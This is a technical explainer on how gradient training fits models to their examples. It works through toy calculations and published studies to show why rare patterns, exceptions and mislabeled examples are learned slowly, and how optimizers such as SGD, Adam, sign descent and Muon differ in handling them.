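# How gradient training fits a model to its examples, and why it often leaves rare, awkward ones unfitted

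## How training adjusts a model to its examples

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples instead of writing the finished program by hand. A programmer chooses a model, which is a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and collects examples of the task. Each example pairs an input with the output the model should give, such as a photograph with the word "beagle", or a stretch of text with the word that comes next. The programmer then runs a procedure that changes the parameters until the model gives roughly the right output on those examples.

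Nearly all large models, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained with some version of gradient descent. The procedure measures the model's error on a group of examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes those changes and repeats, several hundred thousand times or more in big projects. The error it reduces is an average over examples, and an average can be low even when a few of the errors in it are very high. A trained model can therefore have excellent overall scores and still give wrong answers on examples that break the common pattern. Whether this happens depends on factors including how rare those examples are, how much the model can store and how long training runs.

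### Parameters, loss and the average

Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes training as a search through a space of candidate programs. One very simple space is the set of straight lines, y = a × x + b, where each choice of the two parameters, a and b, gives one line. Her next example is a tiny neural network with ten parameters. It forms two weighted sums of three input numbers (six parameters), replaces any negative sum with zero, and repeats the process on the two results to produce two outputs (four more). Large networks do much the same with far more numbers. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe training set-ups for models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters, though models of that design use only some of their parameters for any one output.

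The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, and training searches for parameters that lower it. For numerical outputs, a common choice is half the squared error, ½ × (output − target)². The half makes the slope of the loss with respect to the output equal to output − target. Image classifiers and language models put a probability on each possible answer, and their usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct one. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Accuracy, which scores one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, is closer to what most people care about, but it is useless as a loss for gradient training because a slight change to one parameter usually leaves the number of right answers unchanged, so there is no slope to follow.

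Training lowers the average of these losses over the training set:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example N) / N

Each of the N training examples has the same weight, 1/N, in the average loss. A thousand near-identical examples together therefore have a thousand times the weight of a single unusual one, however important that one is to someone.

The training error is this average error on the examples in the training set. Developers want low error on new data, so Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, writes the objective as the expected loss over the whole distribution that the data come from. The two errors can differ. For example, a lookup table that stores every training input with its answer has a training error of zero but cannot answer an input it lacks. Developers guard against this by holding some data back. Ettinger, Bertsch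 and colleagues (2025), who describe a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3*, set aside four benchmarks and did not run the models on them before release.

If training on a very large dataset uses each example only once, the loss on a batch just before the update already measures error on new data. The gap between training error and error on new data therefore has little chance to open until training repeats examples.

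### One update

SGD, short for stochastic gradient descent, repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a batch, which is a random group of training examples.
2. Run the model on each input in the batch and compute the loss against the target.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss. The gradient is a list with one slope per parameter: how fast the loss rises as that parameter goes up and the others stay fixed.
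4. Set new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × batch gradient.
5. Return to the first step with another batch.

The minus sign means that each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move. If it is too large, the update overshoots the minimum and may increase the loss, and if it is too small, training takes far more computation than it needs.

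Step 3 takes less computation than it might seem to, because backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, finds every slope in a single backward pass through the network. Cotra contrasts step 3 with a cruder search that tests many small random changes and keeps the best. That search works passably for ten parameters but is hopeless for billions, because a random sample covers so few of the possible directions.

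A two-parameter network shows how backpropagation works. It has one input x, one hidden value h = u × x (set to zero if negative) and one output y = v × h. Let x = 2, the target be 3, u = 0.5 and v = 1. The forward pass gives h = 1 and y = 1, so the loss is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to y, which is 1 − 3 = −2. Since y = v × h, the slope for v is −2 × h = −2, and the slope for h is −2 × v = −2. Since h = u × x, the slope for u is −2 × x = −4. Each slope after the first is computed from an earlier one, and in a network with many layers this reuse accounts for all the computation saved. At a learning rate of 0.1, v goes from 1 to 1.2 and u from 0.5 to 0.9. The output rises from 1 to 2.16 and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.35.

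Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus in an order that avoids repeating multiplications. Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the earliest neural networks, wrote of "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 but had no working method for it. Several people later derived versions independently. A 1986 account by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the technique popular for networks with several layers.

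### A thousand examples and one number

A toy problem shows the effect of averaging. The training set has 1,000 examples. The target is 0 for the 990 ordinary examples and 1 for the 10 exceptions, which are correctly labeled examples that break a rule most others follow. The model outputs one constant, c, whatever the input. The loss is half the squared error, so its slope with respect to c is c for an ordinary example and c − 1 for an exception.

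If c starts at 0.5, the full gradient, which is the average slope over all thousand examples, is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.49. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes c to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.451.

Computing the full gradient requires going through the entire dataset for a single step, which is impractical with trillions of words of text. Training can use small batches instead, here of ten examples each. A batch of only ordinary examples has a gradient of 0.5, and c becomes 0.45. A batch with one exception has a gradient of (9 × 0.5 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.4, and c becomes 0.46. Only about 9.6% of batches contain any exception, so in roughly nine updates out of ten, c moves as it would if the exceptions did not exist.

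On average, though, exceptions affect a batch update as much as they affect a full-gradient update. A batch of ten holds 0.1 exceptions on average, and each one leaves c 0.01 higher than it would otherwise be, so the mean of c after one update is 0.45 + 0.001 = 0.451, the same as with the full gradient. The same holds for any random batch of b examples out of N. Each example has a b/N chance of being in the batch, and when it is, it contributes its own gradient divided by b. Its expected contribution is therefore b/N × 1/b, or 1/N, of its gradient, which is its share of the full average. Summed over all the examples, the expected batch gradient equals the full gradient.

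Apte describes the batch gradient as theorists do, as the true gradient plus noise with a mean of zero. A batch four times as large needs four times the computing but only halves the typical size of the noise. The learning rate also has to change with the batch size. A common rule scales it with the square root of the batch size, though Tao and colleagues found that the rule needed a small correction in their tuning runs.

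The argument depends on drawing examples at random, which takes some engineering in large projects. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models from Arcee, describes a common way of cutting text into training sequences that can spread a long document across several sequences in the same batch. One subject can then take up a much larger share of the batch than of the dataset. The report argues, informally, that each update in effect fits the model to a slightly different dataset, and that later updates have to undo the difference. Arcee's engineers built a buffer that mixes pieces of many documents, and measured the imbalance as the gap between the highest loss on any part of a batch and the average over all its parts. In a small experiment, the buffer reduced this gap by 46%, a reduction that took a batch seven times as large without the buffer.

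### Where the toy model settles

Repeating the full-gradient update moves c from 0.451 to 0.407, and each further update shrinks its distance to 0.01 by a tenth. After ten updates c is about 0.18, and after fifty about 0.0125. It settles at 0.01, the average target, because the slopes cancel there. The 990 ordinary examples pull c downward with a strength of 0.01 each, 9.9 in all, and the 10 exceptions pull it upward with 0.99 each, also 9.9 in all.

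At that point the mean squared error is 0.0099, down from 0.25 at the start. The squared error is 0.0001 for an ordinary example and 0.98 for each exception, so the exceptions account for about 99% of the remaining error despite being only 1% of the examples. Training worked as intended, but it increased the error on each exception almost fourfold, from 0.25, while reducing the average error by a factor of about 25.

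Testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem. If the new examples come from the same source, with the same 1% of exceptions, the expected error on them is 0.0099, equal to the training error. To notice the problem, someone would have to score the exceptions separately.

The toy model outputs a single constant, which cannot be 0 for some inputs and 1 for others, so it cannot fit the exceptions. Its capacity, meaning how much information about the data it can store, is too small. A real network that takes the input into account can often fit all thousand examples, at least in principle, though gradient training may not reach that fit or may reach it slowly.

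With batches of ten, c keeps fluctuating. At c = 0.01, an all-ordinary batch moves it down to 0.009, and a batch with one exception moves it up to 0.019, so c drifts down slowly and occasionally jumps up. In the long run it hovers around 0.01 with a typical deviation of about 0.007, which is large relative to c itself. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the deviation to about 0.002, but c then moves much more slowly from 0.5 toward 0.01.

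Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro worked out how to avoid that trade-off in 1951, before anyone trained neural networks this way. They wanted to find the point at which a quantity takes a desired value when every measurement of it is noisy, and they did so by taking steps that shrink at the right pace. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the search can reach its goal from any starting point, while their squares must add up to something finite, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. A learning rate of 1/t at update t meets both conditions. With this rate, c in the toy problem after t updates is exactly the average target over all the batches so far, so it converges to 0.01 by the law of large numbers.

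A year after the Robbins–Monro method appeared, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published a version for finding the minimum or maximum of a function. Rosenblatt applied the idea to a neural network, the perceptron, later in the 1950s. Apte observes that plain SGD is exactly the Robbins–Monro method. The guarantee is weaker for a network with many layers than for the toy example. Under some conditions on the loss and the noise, the parameters keep returning to places where the average loss is nearly flat, but it may be lower elsewhere.

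### What real training runs add

Few large training runs use the bare update. Momentum, which dates to the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak's work in 1964, replaces the batch gradient with a running total: new total = β × old total + new gradient. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets β to 0.95 for most of the network. At that value, each gradient's influence halves about every 14 updates. Noise from single batches tends to cancel within the total, while a direction that many batches share builds up.

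Adam, introduced in 2014, scales each parameter's update separately. It keeps one running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter whose slope is steadily 0.001 then moves about as far per update as one whose slope is steadily 1. This matters for rare patterns, whose gradients are absent from most batches. Apte reports that since 2025 developers have increasingly moved from AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, to an optimizer named Muon. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions. Developers rarely use it alone. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses Muon for most parameters and AdamW for the rest, as do the Trinity models.

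Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update:

new parameters = (1 − learning rate × decay strength) × old parameters − learning rate × update

Here "update" means the direction that SGD, Adam or Muon produces. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives 0.1 as the standard strength of weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003, that takes 0.003% off each parameter at each step, which adds up over many steps. Weight decay was originally meant to prevent overfitting, which is fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new data. Apte argues that overfitting is unlikely in modern training because the training data far outnumber the parameters, and that decay is now useful mostly for keeping training stable.

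That argument is weaker when a developer repeats the data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the best decay strength rose with the number of repetitions, reaching as much as 1.6 for a model of 30 million parameters. AdamW applies the decay once per update, so smaller batches shrink the weights more over the same data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) therefore tuned batch size and decay strength together.

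Decay also moves the point where training settles. Apte proves this for a loss of the form ½ × a × (w − w*)², which is lowest at w*. With a constant decay strength λ, plain gradient descent ends at a × w* / (a + λ) instead. The toy problem has this form, with a = 1 and w* = 0.01, so a decay strength of 0.1 lowers the final c from 0.01 to about 0.0091. Only the ten exceptions held c above zero, so the decay removes part of their already small effect. Apte proposes weakening the decay as the learning rate falls. In a test with Muon on a 932-million-parameter model, this reached the same loss on held-out text in about 30% fewer updates.

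A learning-rate schedule is a looser version of Robbins and Monro's shrinking steps. Most large training runs start with a warmup, which raises the rate from near zero to its peak, and then lower it along a curve, often part of a cosine. Ettinger and colleagues publish their settings in full. Their models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and are trained to predict each token from the text before it.

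| First training stage | Olmo 3 Base 7B | Olmo 3 Base 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
| Warmup | 2,000 updates | 2,000 updates |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Final learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.000062 |
| Tokens per batch | 4,194,304 | 8,388,608 |
| Tokens in total | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Updates (total ÷ batch) | about 1.41 million | about 656,000 |

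Both models also use gradient clipping, which scales the gradient vector down to a length of 1.0 whenever it is longer. The larger model has the higher learning rate, which is unusual, as the paper acknowledges, though it adds that the larger batch partly makes up for this. The rate falls to about a tenth of its peak by the end of the first stage and reaches zero only in a later stage, which uses 100 billion tokens of selected text.

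A learning-rate schedule can have several distinct stages. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, which took roughly 447,000 updates. After a warmup of 2,000 updates, the learning rate stayed at 0.00026 until 28 trillion tokens, fell to a tenth of that rate by 40 trillion, and stayed there until the end of training.

An epoch is one full pass through the training examples, which trainers usually shuffle and then work through in order. In the toy problem, an epoch is 100 batches of ten, and at most ten of those batches contain an exception. Small models may train for dozens of epochs. Olmo 3 Base 7B trained for one and the 32B model for slightly less, but the training mix itself contains repeats. Ettinger and colleagues repeated 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages to supply 152 billion tokens of the mix, so the average page appeared more than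 four times. For general web pages, they dropped the lowest-quality 40% and repeated the best up to seven times. Such choices determine how rare an example is before training begins.

### Three kinds of awkward example

A model may fail to fit other kinds of examples besides the exceptions in the toy problem. Suppose a model learns to put English verbs into the past tense from pairs such as walk–walked. Abseil–abseiled is a rare valid case, because few texts contain the verb but the answer is correct and follows the ordinary rule. Slay–slew is an exception, which is correct but breaks the rule. Stay–stew is a mislabeled example, since the correct answer is stayed, and a model that fits it has learned a mistake. People often call all of these outliers, a looser word for any example that lies far from most others in its input, its label or both.

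A good learner would extend the rule to "abseil", memorize "slew" as an exception, and ignore "stew". The loss provides no basis for these distinctions because it depends only on the model's output and the recorded target. A model that adds "-ed" to every verb produces "slayed" and "stayed". Neither matches the recorded target, so the model gets much the same push to change each answer.

Suppose the ten targets of 1 in the toy problem are typing errors and should have been 0. The gradient of 0.49, the 9.6% of batches, the resting point of 0.01 and the squared error of 0.98 on each of the ten would all stay the same. But c = 0.01, which fails on those ten cases if they are real exceptions, would now be very nearly the right answer everywhere. A more capable model that output 1 on those ten inputs would have a lower training loss but give worse answers.

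If the model applies the "-ed" rule to unfamiliar verbs, its loss on a rare valid case such as abseil–abseiled is as low as on walk–walked. Otherwise, the loss is high and the pair looks just like an exception. So a developer who sorts the training set by loss, highest first, will find exceptions and typing errors together at the top, with the rare valid cases the model has not yet fitted scattered among them.

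Telling errors from true exceptions takes information from outside the loss. A dictionary, or a second person labeling the same verb, would settle whether "stew" is correct. More data of the same kind also helps, since "slew" will turn up again in other texts and a random typing error probably will not. But a systematic error, such as one from a labeler who misunderstood the instructions, recurs as reliably as a true exception. The line between a rule and its exceptions also shifts with the amount of data. Ring–rang looks like an oddity until the data includes sing–sang and drink–drank, which make it part of a small pattern.

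Test sets also contain wrong labels, which limits what we can learn from a score. Ettinger and colleagues note that on some benchmarks, models' error rates level off near the rate of labeling errors in the benchmark. Beyond that point, a model can improve its score only by matching the wrong labels.

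## Why rare patterns are learned slowly

The one-constant toy model lacks the capacity to fit its ten exceptions. A larger model with enough capacity can still leave such examples unfitted for a long time, because plain gradient descent corrects an error more slowly the rarer it is in the training data.

Frequency enters through the average. Suppose the training set contains several patterns, and pattern k accounts for a fraction π_k of the examples. Grouping the examples by pattern turns the average loss into

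average loss = π₁ × L₁ + π₂ × L₂ + π₃ × L₃ + …

where L_k is the average loss on the examples of pattern k. If some parameter affects only pattern k, the other terms do not change when it moves, so its slope is π_k times the slope of L_k. A parameter that matters for one example in a thousand has a thousandth of the slope it would have if it mattered equally for all of them, and gradient descent moves it a thousandth as far.

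Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work this out on a deliberately oversimplified problem. Each pattern has its own parameter w_k, whose best value is 0, and the loss on the pattern is ½ × w_k². The slope of the average loss with respect to w_k is then π_k × w_k, and one update at learning rate α gives

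new w_k = w_k − α × π_k × w_k = (1 − απ_k) × w_k

After t updates, a fraction (1 − απ_k)^t of the original error remains. At a learning rate of 1, the time needed to halve the error is roughly inversely proportional to the frequency:

| Frequency of the pattern | Updates needed to halve its error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | about 7 |
| 0.01 | about 69 |
| 0.001 | about 693 |
| 0.0001 | about 6,931 |

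Raising the learning rate speeds up learning of rare patterns, but the most common pattern limits how high the rate can go. If that pattern has a frequency of 0.5, a learning rate of 2 removes its whole error in one update. A higher rate overshoots, and above 4 each update leaves the error larger than before, so training diverges. For a pattern with a frequency of 0.001, halving the error takes about 346 updates at a learning rate of 2 and about 173 at a rate just below 4. Because the common pattern is 500 times as frequent as the rare one, a rate that suits the common pattern is 500 times too low for the rare one, and plain gradient descent uses the same rate for both.

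With cross-entropy loss, the slope shrinks as the probability on the right answer approaches 1, so each halving of the error takes longer than the last. Kunstner and colleagues prove that, for a very simple classifier trained in tiny steps, the loss on class k after a long time t is proportional to 1/(π_k × t), where π_k is the fraction of examples in that class. A class one-tenth as common therefore takes ten times as long to reach the same loss.

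### A parameter for the exceptions

The toy problem shows the same delay once the model has a second parameter, d, which adds to the output only on the exceptions, assuming something in the input identifies them. The output is c on the 990 ordinary examples and c + d on the 10 exceptions, so c = 0 and d = 1 fits all 1,000. The slope for d is 0.01 × (c + d − 1), where 0.01 is the frequency of the exceptions.

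With a learning rate of 0.5 and starting values of c = 0.5 and d = 0, ten full-gradient updates bring c to about 0.010, where it settled when it was the only parameter, but raise d to only 0.044. The distance between d and 1 then halves about every 140 updates, so d passes 0.5 after about 140 updates, 0.9 after 465 and 0.99 after 930.

In the first ten updates, the squared error on the exceptions rises from 0.25 to 0.90, because c falls much faster than d rises. The mean squared error drops from 0.25 to 0.009 over the same updates, so anyone watching only the average would think training had nearly finished. The error on the exceptions doesn't return to 0.25 until about update 139. At the lower learning rate of 0.1, each halving of that error takes about 700 updates. Above a rate of about 2, c diverges, so no usable constant rate brings the halving time below about 35 updates.

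### Words, digits and barcodes

Word frequencies in ordinary text vary enormously. Under Zipf's law, which natural language roughly follows, the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, the 170 or so most common words would make up half of the text, and the remaining 49,800 would make up the other half. Slow learning on rare words therefore also slows the fall in average loss. If the data instead had two classes and the rare one made up only 1% of it, slow learning on that class would have little effect on the average loss.

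Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model design, on the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data, and tracked the loss on each group. SGD reduced the loss on the common tokens but made little or no progress on the rarest. After 15,000 updates, its loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training, much as in the toy problem. Adam reduced the loss on all ten groups. SGD and Adam differed in the same way on held-out text, so Adam's gains on rare tokens were not just overfitting.

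Language models differ from image classifiers in many ways besides word frequency, so the researchers also altered an easy image task. They used a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 training images for each of ten classes. They copied images from it and added a small barcode encoding a 10-bit number to a corner of each copy. Each combination of digit and barcode was a new class, which added 10,240 classes of five images each, together about half the data. On the original digits, both gradient descent and Adam brought a small network's loss to nearly zero. On the combined set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half, while Adam made progress on both halves.

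The barcoded images that gradient descent had failed to fit were easy to fit without the common classes. When Kunstner and colleagues trained the same network on the barcoded images alone, where every class is equally common, both methods reached negligible error within 200 updates. A similar contrast appeared with photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled image collection. SGD and Adam did about equally well on a subset with ten images per class, but SGD fell behind when the class sizes followed Zipf's law.

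The low weight of a rare class in the average over examples is enough to delay learning, even without random sampling. The digit experiments used the entire training set for every update, so each rare image contributed every time, and gradient descent was still slow. The researchers saw the same thing with a small language model trained on full batches. These results fit the fact that a random SGD batch has the same expected gradient as the full dataset. SGD also draws rare examples infrequently, but Kunstner and colleagues did not measure how much this sampling noise adds to the delay.

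Gradient descent can eventually fit rare examples if training lasts long enough. In one linear model, the loss on the rarest classes took about 1,000 full-gradient updates to drop below its starting value, but gradient descent eventually fit every class. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter language model with Adam and switched to SGD at various points. When the model went through 10 million tokens of simple stories 80 times, SGD was slower than Adam but got the training loss close to zero. Most large language models train for closer to one pass than 80, and on a single pass through a billion tokens of web text, SGD was still behind Adam at the end.

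### When rarity makes no difference

Rarity alone does not make a class slow to learn. Kunstner and colleagues give an example in which class sizes differ greatly and gradient descent still fits every class quickly. The example requires nearly orthogonal inputs, meaning that the dot product of any two is close to zero.

How quickly a model learns an example depends on how training on other examples affects it. In a linear model, a gradient step on one example changes the weights along that example's input, which changes the output on a second example in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs. If the inputs in a common class are similar, thousands of small updates add up, and the whole class improves quickly. If all the inputs are orthogonal to each other, gradient descent learns each example separately, at a speed that does not depend on the size of its class. The learning rate can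 also be set higher in this case, because no direction has thousands of examples contributing to it.

Kunstner and colleagues showed this with high-dimensional random inputs. The rare classes kept up with the common ones when the input values averaged zero, which makes the inputs almost orthogonal, but fell behind when the values averaged one, which gives all the inputs a large shared component. Real language models seem to resemble the second case. Their internal vectors for different tokens tend to point in similar directions, increasingly so in deeper layers, and the gap between common and rare tokens appeared even when the researchers trained only the last layer.

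The π in the formula is the frequency of whatever the examples have in common, which may not match a predefined class. "Slew" is a rare word, but a model that has learned "threw" and "grew" may already have part of what it needs to produce it. If an exception resembles nothing else in the data, only its own examples contribute to the gradient for learning it.

### How the delay grows with the vocabulary

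In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how long training takes when word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Their model predicts the next word from the current one alone, with squared error as the loss. It can be solved without gradient descent, but its training is simple enough to analyze exactly.

Suppose the learning rate is as high as it can go without overshooting on the commonest word, that is, 1/π₁. Under Zipf's law, the error on the word of rank k then shrinks by a fraction 1/k at each update. After t updates, the model has largely learned the words up to a rank of around t and has barely begun on those far beyond it. Ranks 10 to 100 make up about as much of the text as ranks 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, so every tenfold increase in training time removes about the same amount of error. For a large vocabulary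 of d words, the result is

fraction of removable error left after t updates ≈ 1 − log(2t) / log(d)

Solving for t gives about ½ × d^(1 − ε) updates to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its starting value. With 32,000 words, removing half of the error takes about 90 updates, but removing 90% takes about 5,700. Doubling the vocabulary makes removing 90% take almost 1.9 times as many updates. These figures come from a formula for the limit of very large vocabularies, and Kunstner and Bach warn that real cases can approach that limit slowly. On web text with 32,000 tokens, the measured error was close to the predicted curve but did not match it exactly.

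Zipf's law is close to the worst case for gradient descent. If the frequency of the kth most common word fell faster than 1/k, say as 1/k², rare words would make up so little of the text that the number of updates needed would not grow with the vocabulary.

In *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, Yadav, Xie and Li (2025) reach a similar result for cross-entropy, in a model that learns only how common each token is. Each token has a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The slope for a score is the predicted probability minus the true frequency. With 10,000 tokens and equal scores at the start, every predicted probability is 0.0001, so the slope for a rare token is below 0.0001. A token half as common as another needs a score about 0.69 lower, and with slopes this small, training takes thousands of updates to produce that difference. Yadav and colleagues prove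 that the number of updates gradient descent needs to reach a fixed small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size.

They got this model by simplifying a one-layer language model. They trained only its output layer, then removed attention (the part that combines information from different words), and finally gave every token the same internal vector. At each stage, plain SGD performed worse than a method called sign descent.

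### Using only the sign of the slope

Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss:

new w_k = w_k − α × sign(slope)

Multiplying a slope by π_k does not change its sign, so the frequency does not affect the update. In the toy problem, full-gradient sign descent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes d from 0 to 1 in 100 updates, and would do so even if the exceptions were one in a million. But the steps do not shrink near the goal, so the parameters keep moving back and forth across their best values until someone lowers the learning rate.

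Adam divides each slope by its recent typical size, so a steady slope becomes close to 1 or −1, as in sign descent. To find out which part of this matters, Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small language model in several ways. Normalized gradient descent, which rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length but keeps the proportions between parameters, helped somewhat, as did momentum. Sign descent did more to close the gap between common and rare tokens, with results similar to Adam's. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped plain SGD.

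In Kunstner and Bach's model, the number of updates sign descent needs grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. For 32,000 words, their limiting formula gives roughly 200 updates to remove 90% of the error, compared with 5,700 for gradient descent. Sign descent's advantage depends on the heavy tail of word frequencies. If the frequency of the kth most common word falls as 1/k², a larger vocabulary slows sign descent but not gradient descent.

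Zhang and colleagues showed where in the network Adam helps most by training a language model with SGD except for selected layers, which they trained with Adam. Using Adam for the output layer alone closed 69% of the gap in training loss between all-SGD and all-Adam training, and using it for the input embeddings alone closed 33%. Those two layers have separate parameters for each token, so token frequency should matter most there.

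The same study shows that frequency does not fully explain Adam's advantage over SGD. A model trained on the human genome used a vocabulary of only five symbols, which were nearly equally frequent, and SGD still finished with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet test with Zipf-like class sizes, using a more modern vision network and gradient clipping, and the gap in training loss shrank by about 93%, from 0.183 to 0.012. Rare classes make up so much of that dataset that the gap would be much larger if SGD had fitted them far worse than Adam did. Network design can therefore remove most of SGD's disadvantage even when the imbalance stays the same.

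### What small batches do to rare tokens

Sign descent has a different problem with rare tokens when batches are small. If a token is missing from a batch, the slope for its score is slightly positive, because the model gave some probability to a token that did not appear. SGD lowers the score by a tiny amount, but sign descent lowers it by a full step. When the token appears, sign descent raises its score by only one step, which cannot make up for all the steps down. Kar (2026) proves in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that sign descent keeps lowering the score of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches.

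The one-constant toy model has the same problem. With ten examples per batch, about 90% of batches contain no exception, so sign descent with a small learning rate keeps c close to 0 instead of the correct average of 0.01.

Yadav and colleagues found that, in the token-frequency model with 10,000 tokens, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, and a lower loss at 32,768. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar crossover between SGD and Adam in most of their experiments on text, images, molecules and genomes, though the batch size at which Adam began to do better varied widely.

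Adam's running averages soften the problem but do not remove it. When a rare token appears, its large slope immediately raises the average of squared slopes, so Adam divides the upward update by a large number. The average then decays until the token appears again, and Adam divides the small downward updates by smaller and smaller numbers. Kar works out where this ends for a version of Adam without momentum, assuming that the token appears at regular intervals:

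learned probability / true frequency = κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = (1 − β₂) / (frequency × batch size)

Here β₂ is the fraction of the old squared average kept at each update. The ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 5 and 0.03 at κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward updates by the same factor. This bias can move Adam quickly toward a wrong probability. Plain SGD does not have the bias and approaches the right probability, but slowly.

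Kar tested this on a small language model trained on artificial text in batches of 256. When trained using Adam with β₂ at 0.95, the model gave a typical rare token about a fifteenth of the probability warranted by its frequency. Raising β₂ to 0.999 nearly removed the bias. It is not yet known whether the bias matters in large models. With β₂ at 0.95 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about 1 in 80,000. With the same β₂ and Olmo 3 Base 7B's batches of 4.2 million tokens, the threshold would be about 1 in 84 million. The bias is therefore a bigger concern for fine-tuning, which often uses small batches, than for the main training of a large model.

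### Muon and the tail

Sign descent and Adam adjust each parameter separately, which works well when each pattern has its own parameters. In the middle layers of a network, a pattern is usually spread over many parameters that other patterns also use. Muon handles this case better because it adjusts a whole matrix together.

Suppose, for example, that a 2 × 2 matrix has to store two facts, one common and one rare. Storing the common fact means adding 0.5 to all four entries, while storing the rare one means adding 0.5 to the two diagonal entries and subtracting 0.5 from the other two. If the facts have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the downhill direction is their weighted sum, with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. All four entries are positive, so sign descent adds the same amount to each, which stores the common fact and makes no progress on the rare one. Muon splits the weighted sum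 into its perpendicular directions, which here are the two facts with strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, and sets both strengths to 1. The update is then 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which contains equal amounts of both facts.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for facts stored in perpendicular directions. Muon learns all of them almost equally well, but sign descent, which stands in for Adam in the proof, does so only if the facts happen to line up with individual parameters. The assumption of perpendicular directions looks reasonable, since the vectors for 3,000 facts in a Llama 3 model were nearly perpendicular to each other.

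To test the prediction, Wang and colleagues made up biographies of more than 200,000 people and varied how often each person appeared in the training data according to a power law. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model to answer questions about these people. For the people who appeared most often, SGD, Adam and Muon all quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy. For the rare ones, SGD did poorly, Adam did better and Muon did best, with less variation between runs. Most of Muon's benefit remained when the researchers used it only for the parts of the network that earlier work had linked to storing facts.

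Image classifiers show the same pattern. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) tests Muon and Adam on versions of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photo collections in which half the classes had 20 times as many images as the rest. Muon was more accurate on the small classes, and its lead grew with the imbalance. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same on unbalanced handwritten digits. Muon and AdamW did about equally well on the common group, but Muon did better on the rare one.

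Li and colleagues also calculated how quickly the total error falls when some labels are wrong and the frequencies of the facts follow a power law steeper than Zipf's. If the kth most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/k², the excess error shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T updates of gradient descent, but about as fast as 1/T² with Muon. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the error to a tenth takes at least 100 times as many updates with gradient descent and about three times as many with Muon. They proved this for training without momentum and for a matrix large enough to give every fact its own direction. A real model's matrix may not be that large.

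Muon's standard implementation still uses Adam to train the token embeddings and the output layer, where each rare token has its own parameters. The bias that Kar describes can therefore arise even in a model trained with Muon.

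## Why a simple rule is learned before its exceptions

Rarity alone can delay the learning of an exception. In most networks, training on ordinary examples also interferes, because the same parameters produce the output on ordinary examples and on exceptions. An update that improves the common rule therefore also changes the output on exceptions, often for the worse.

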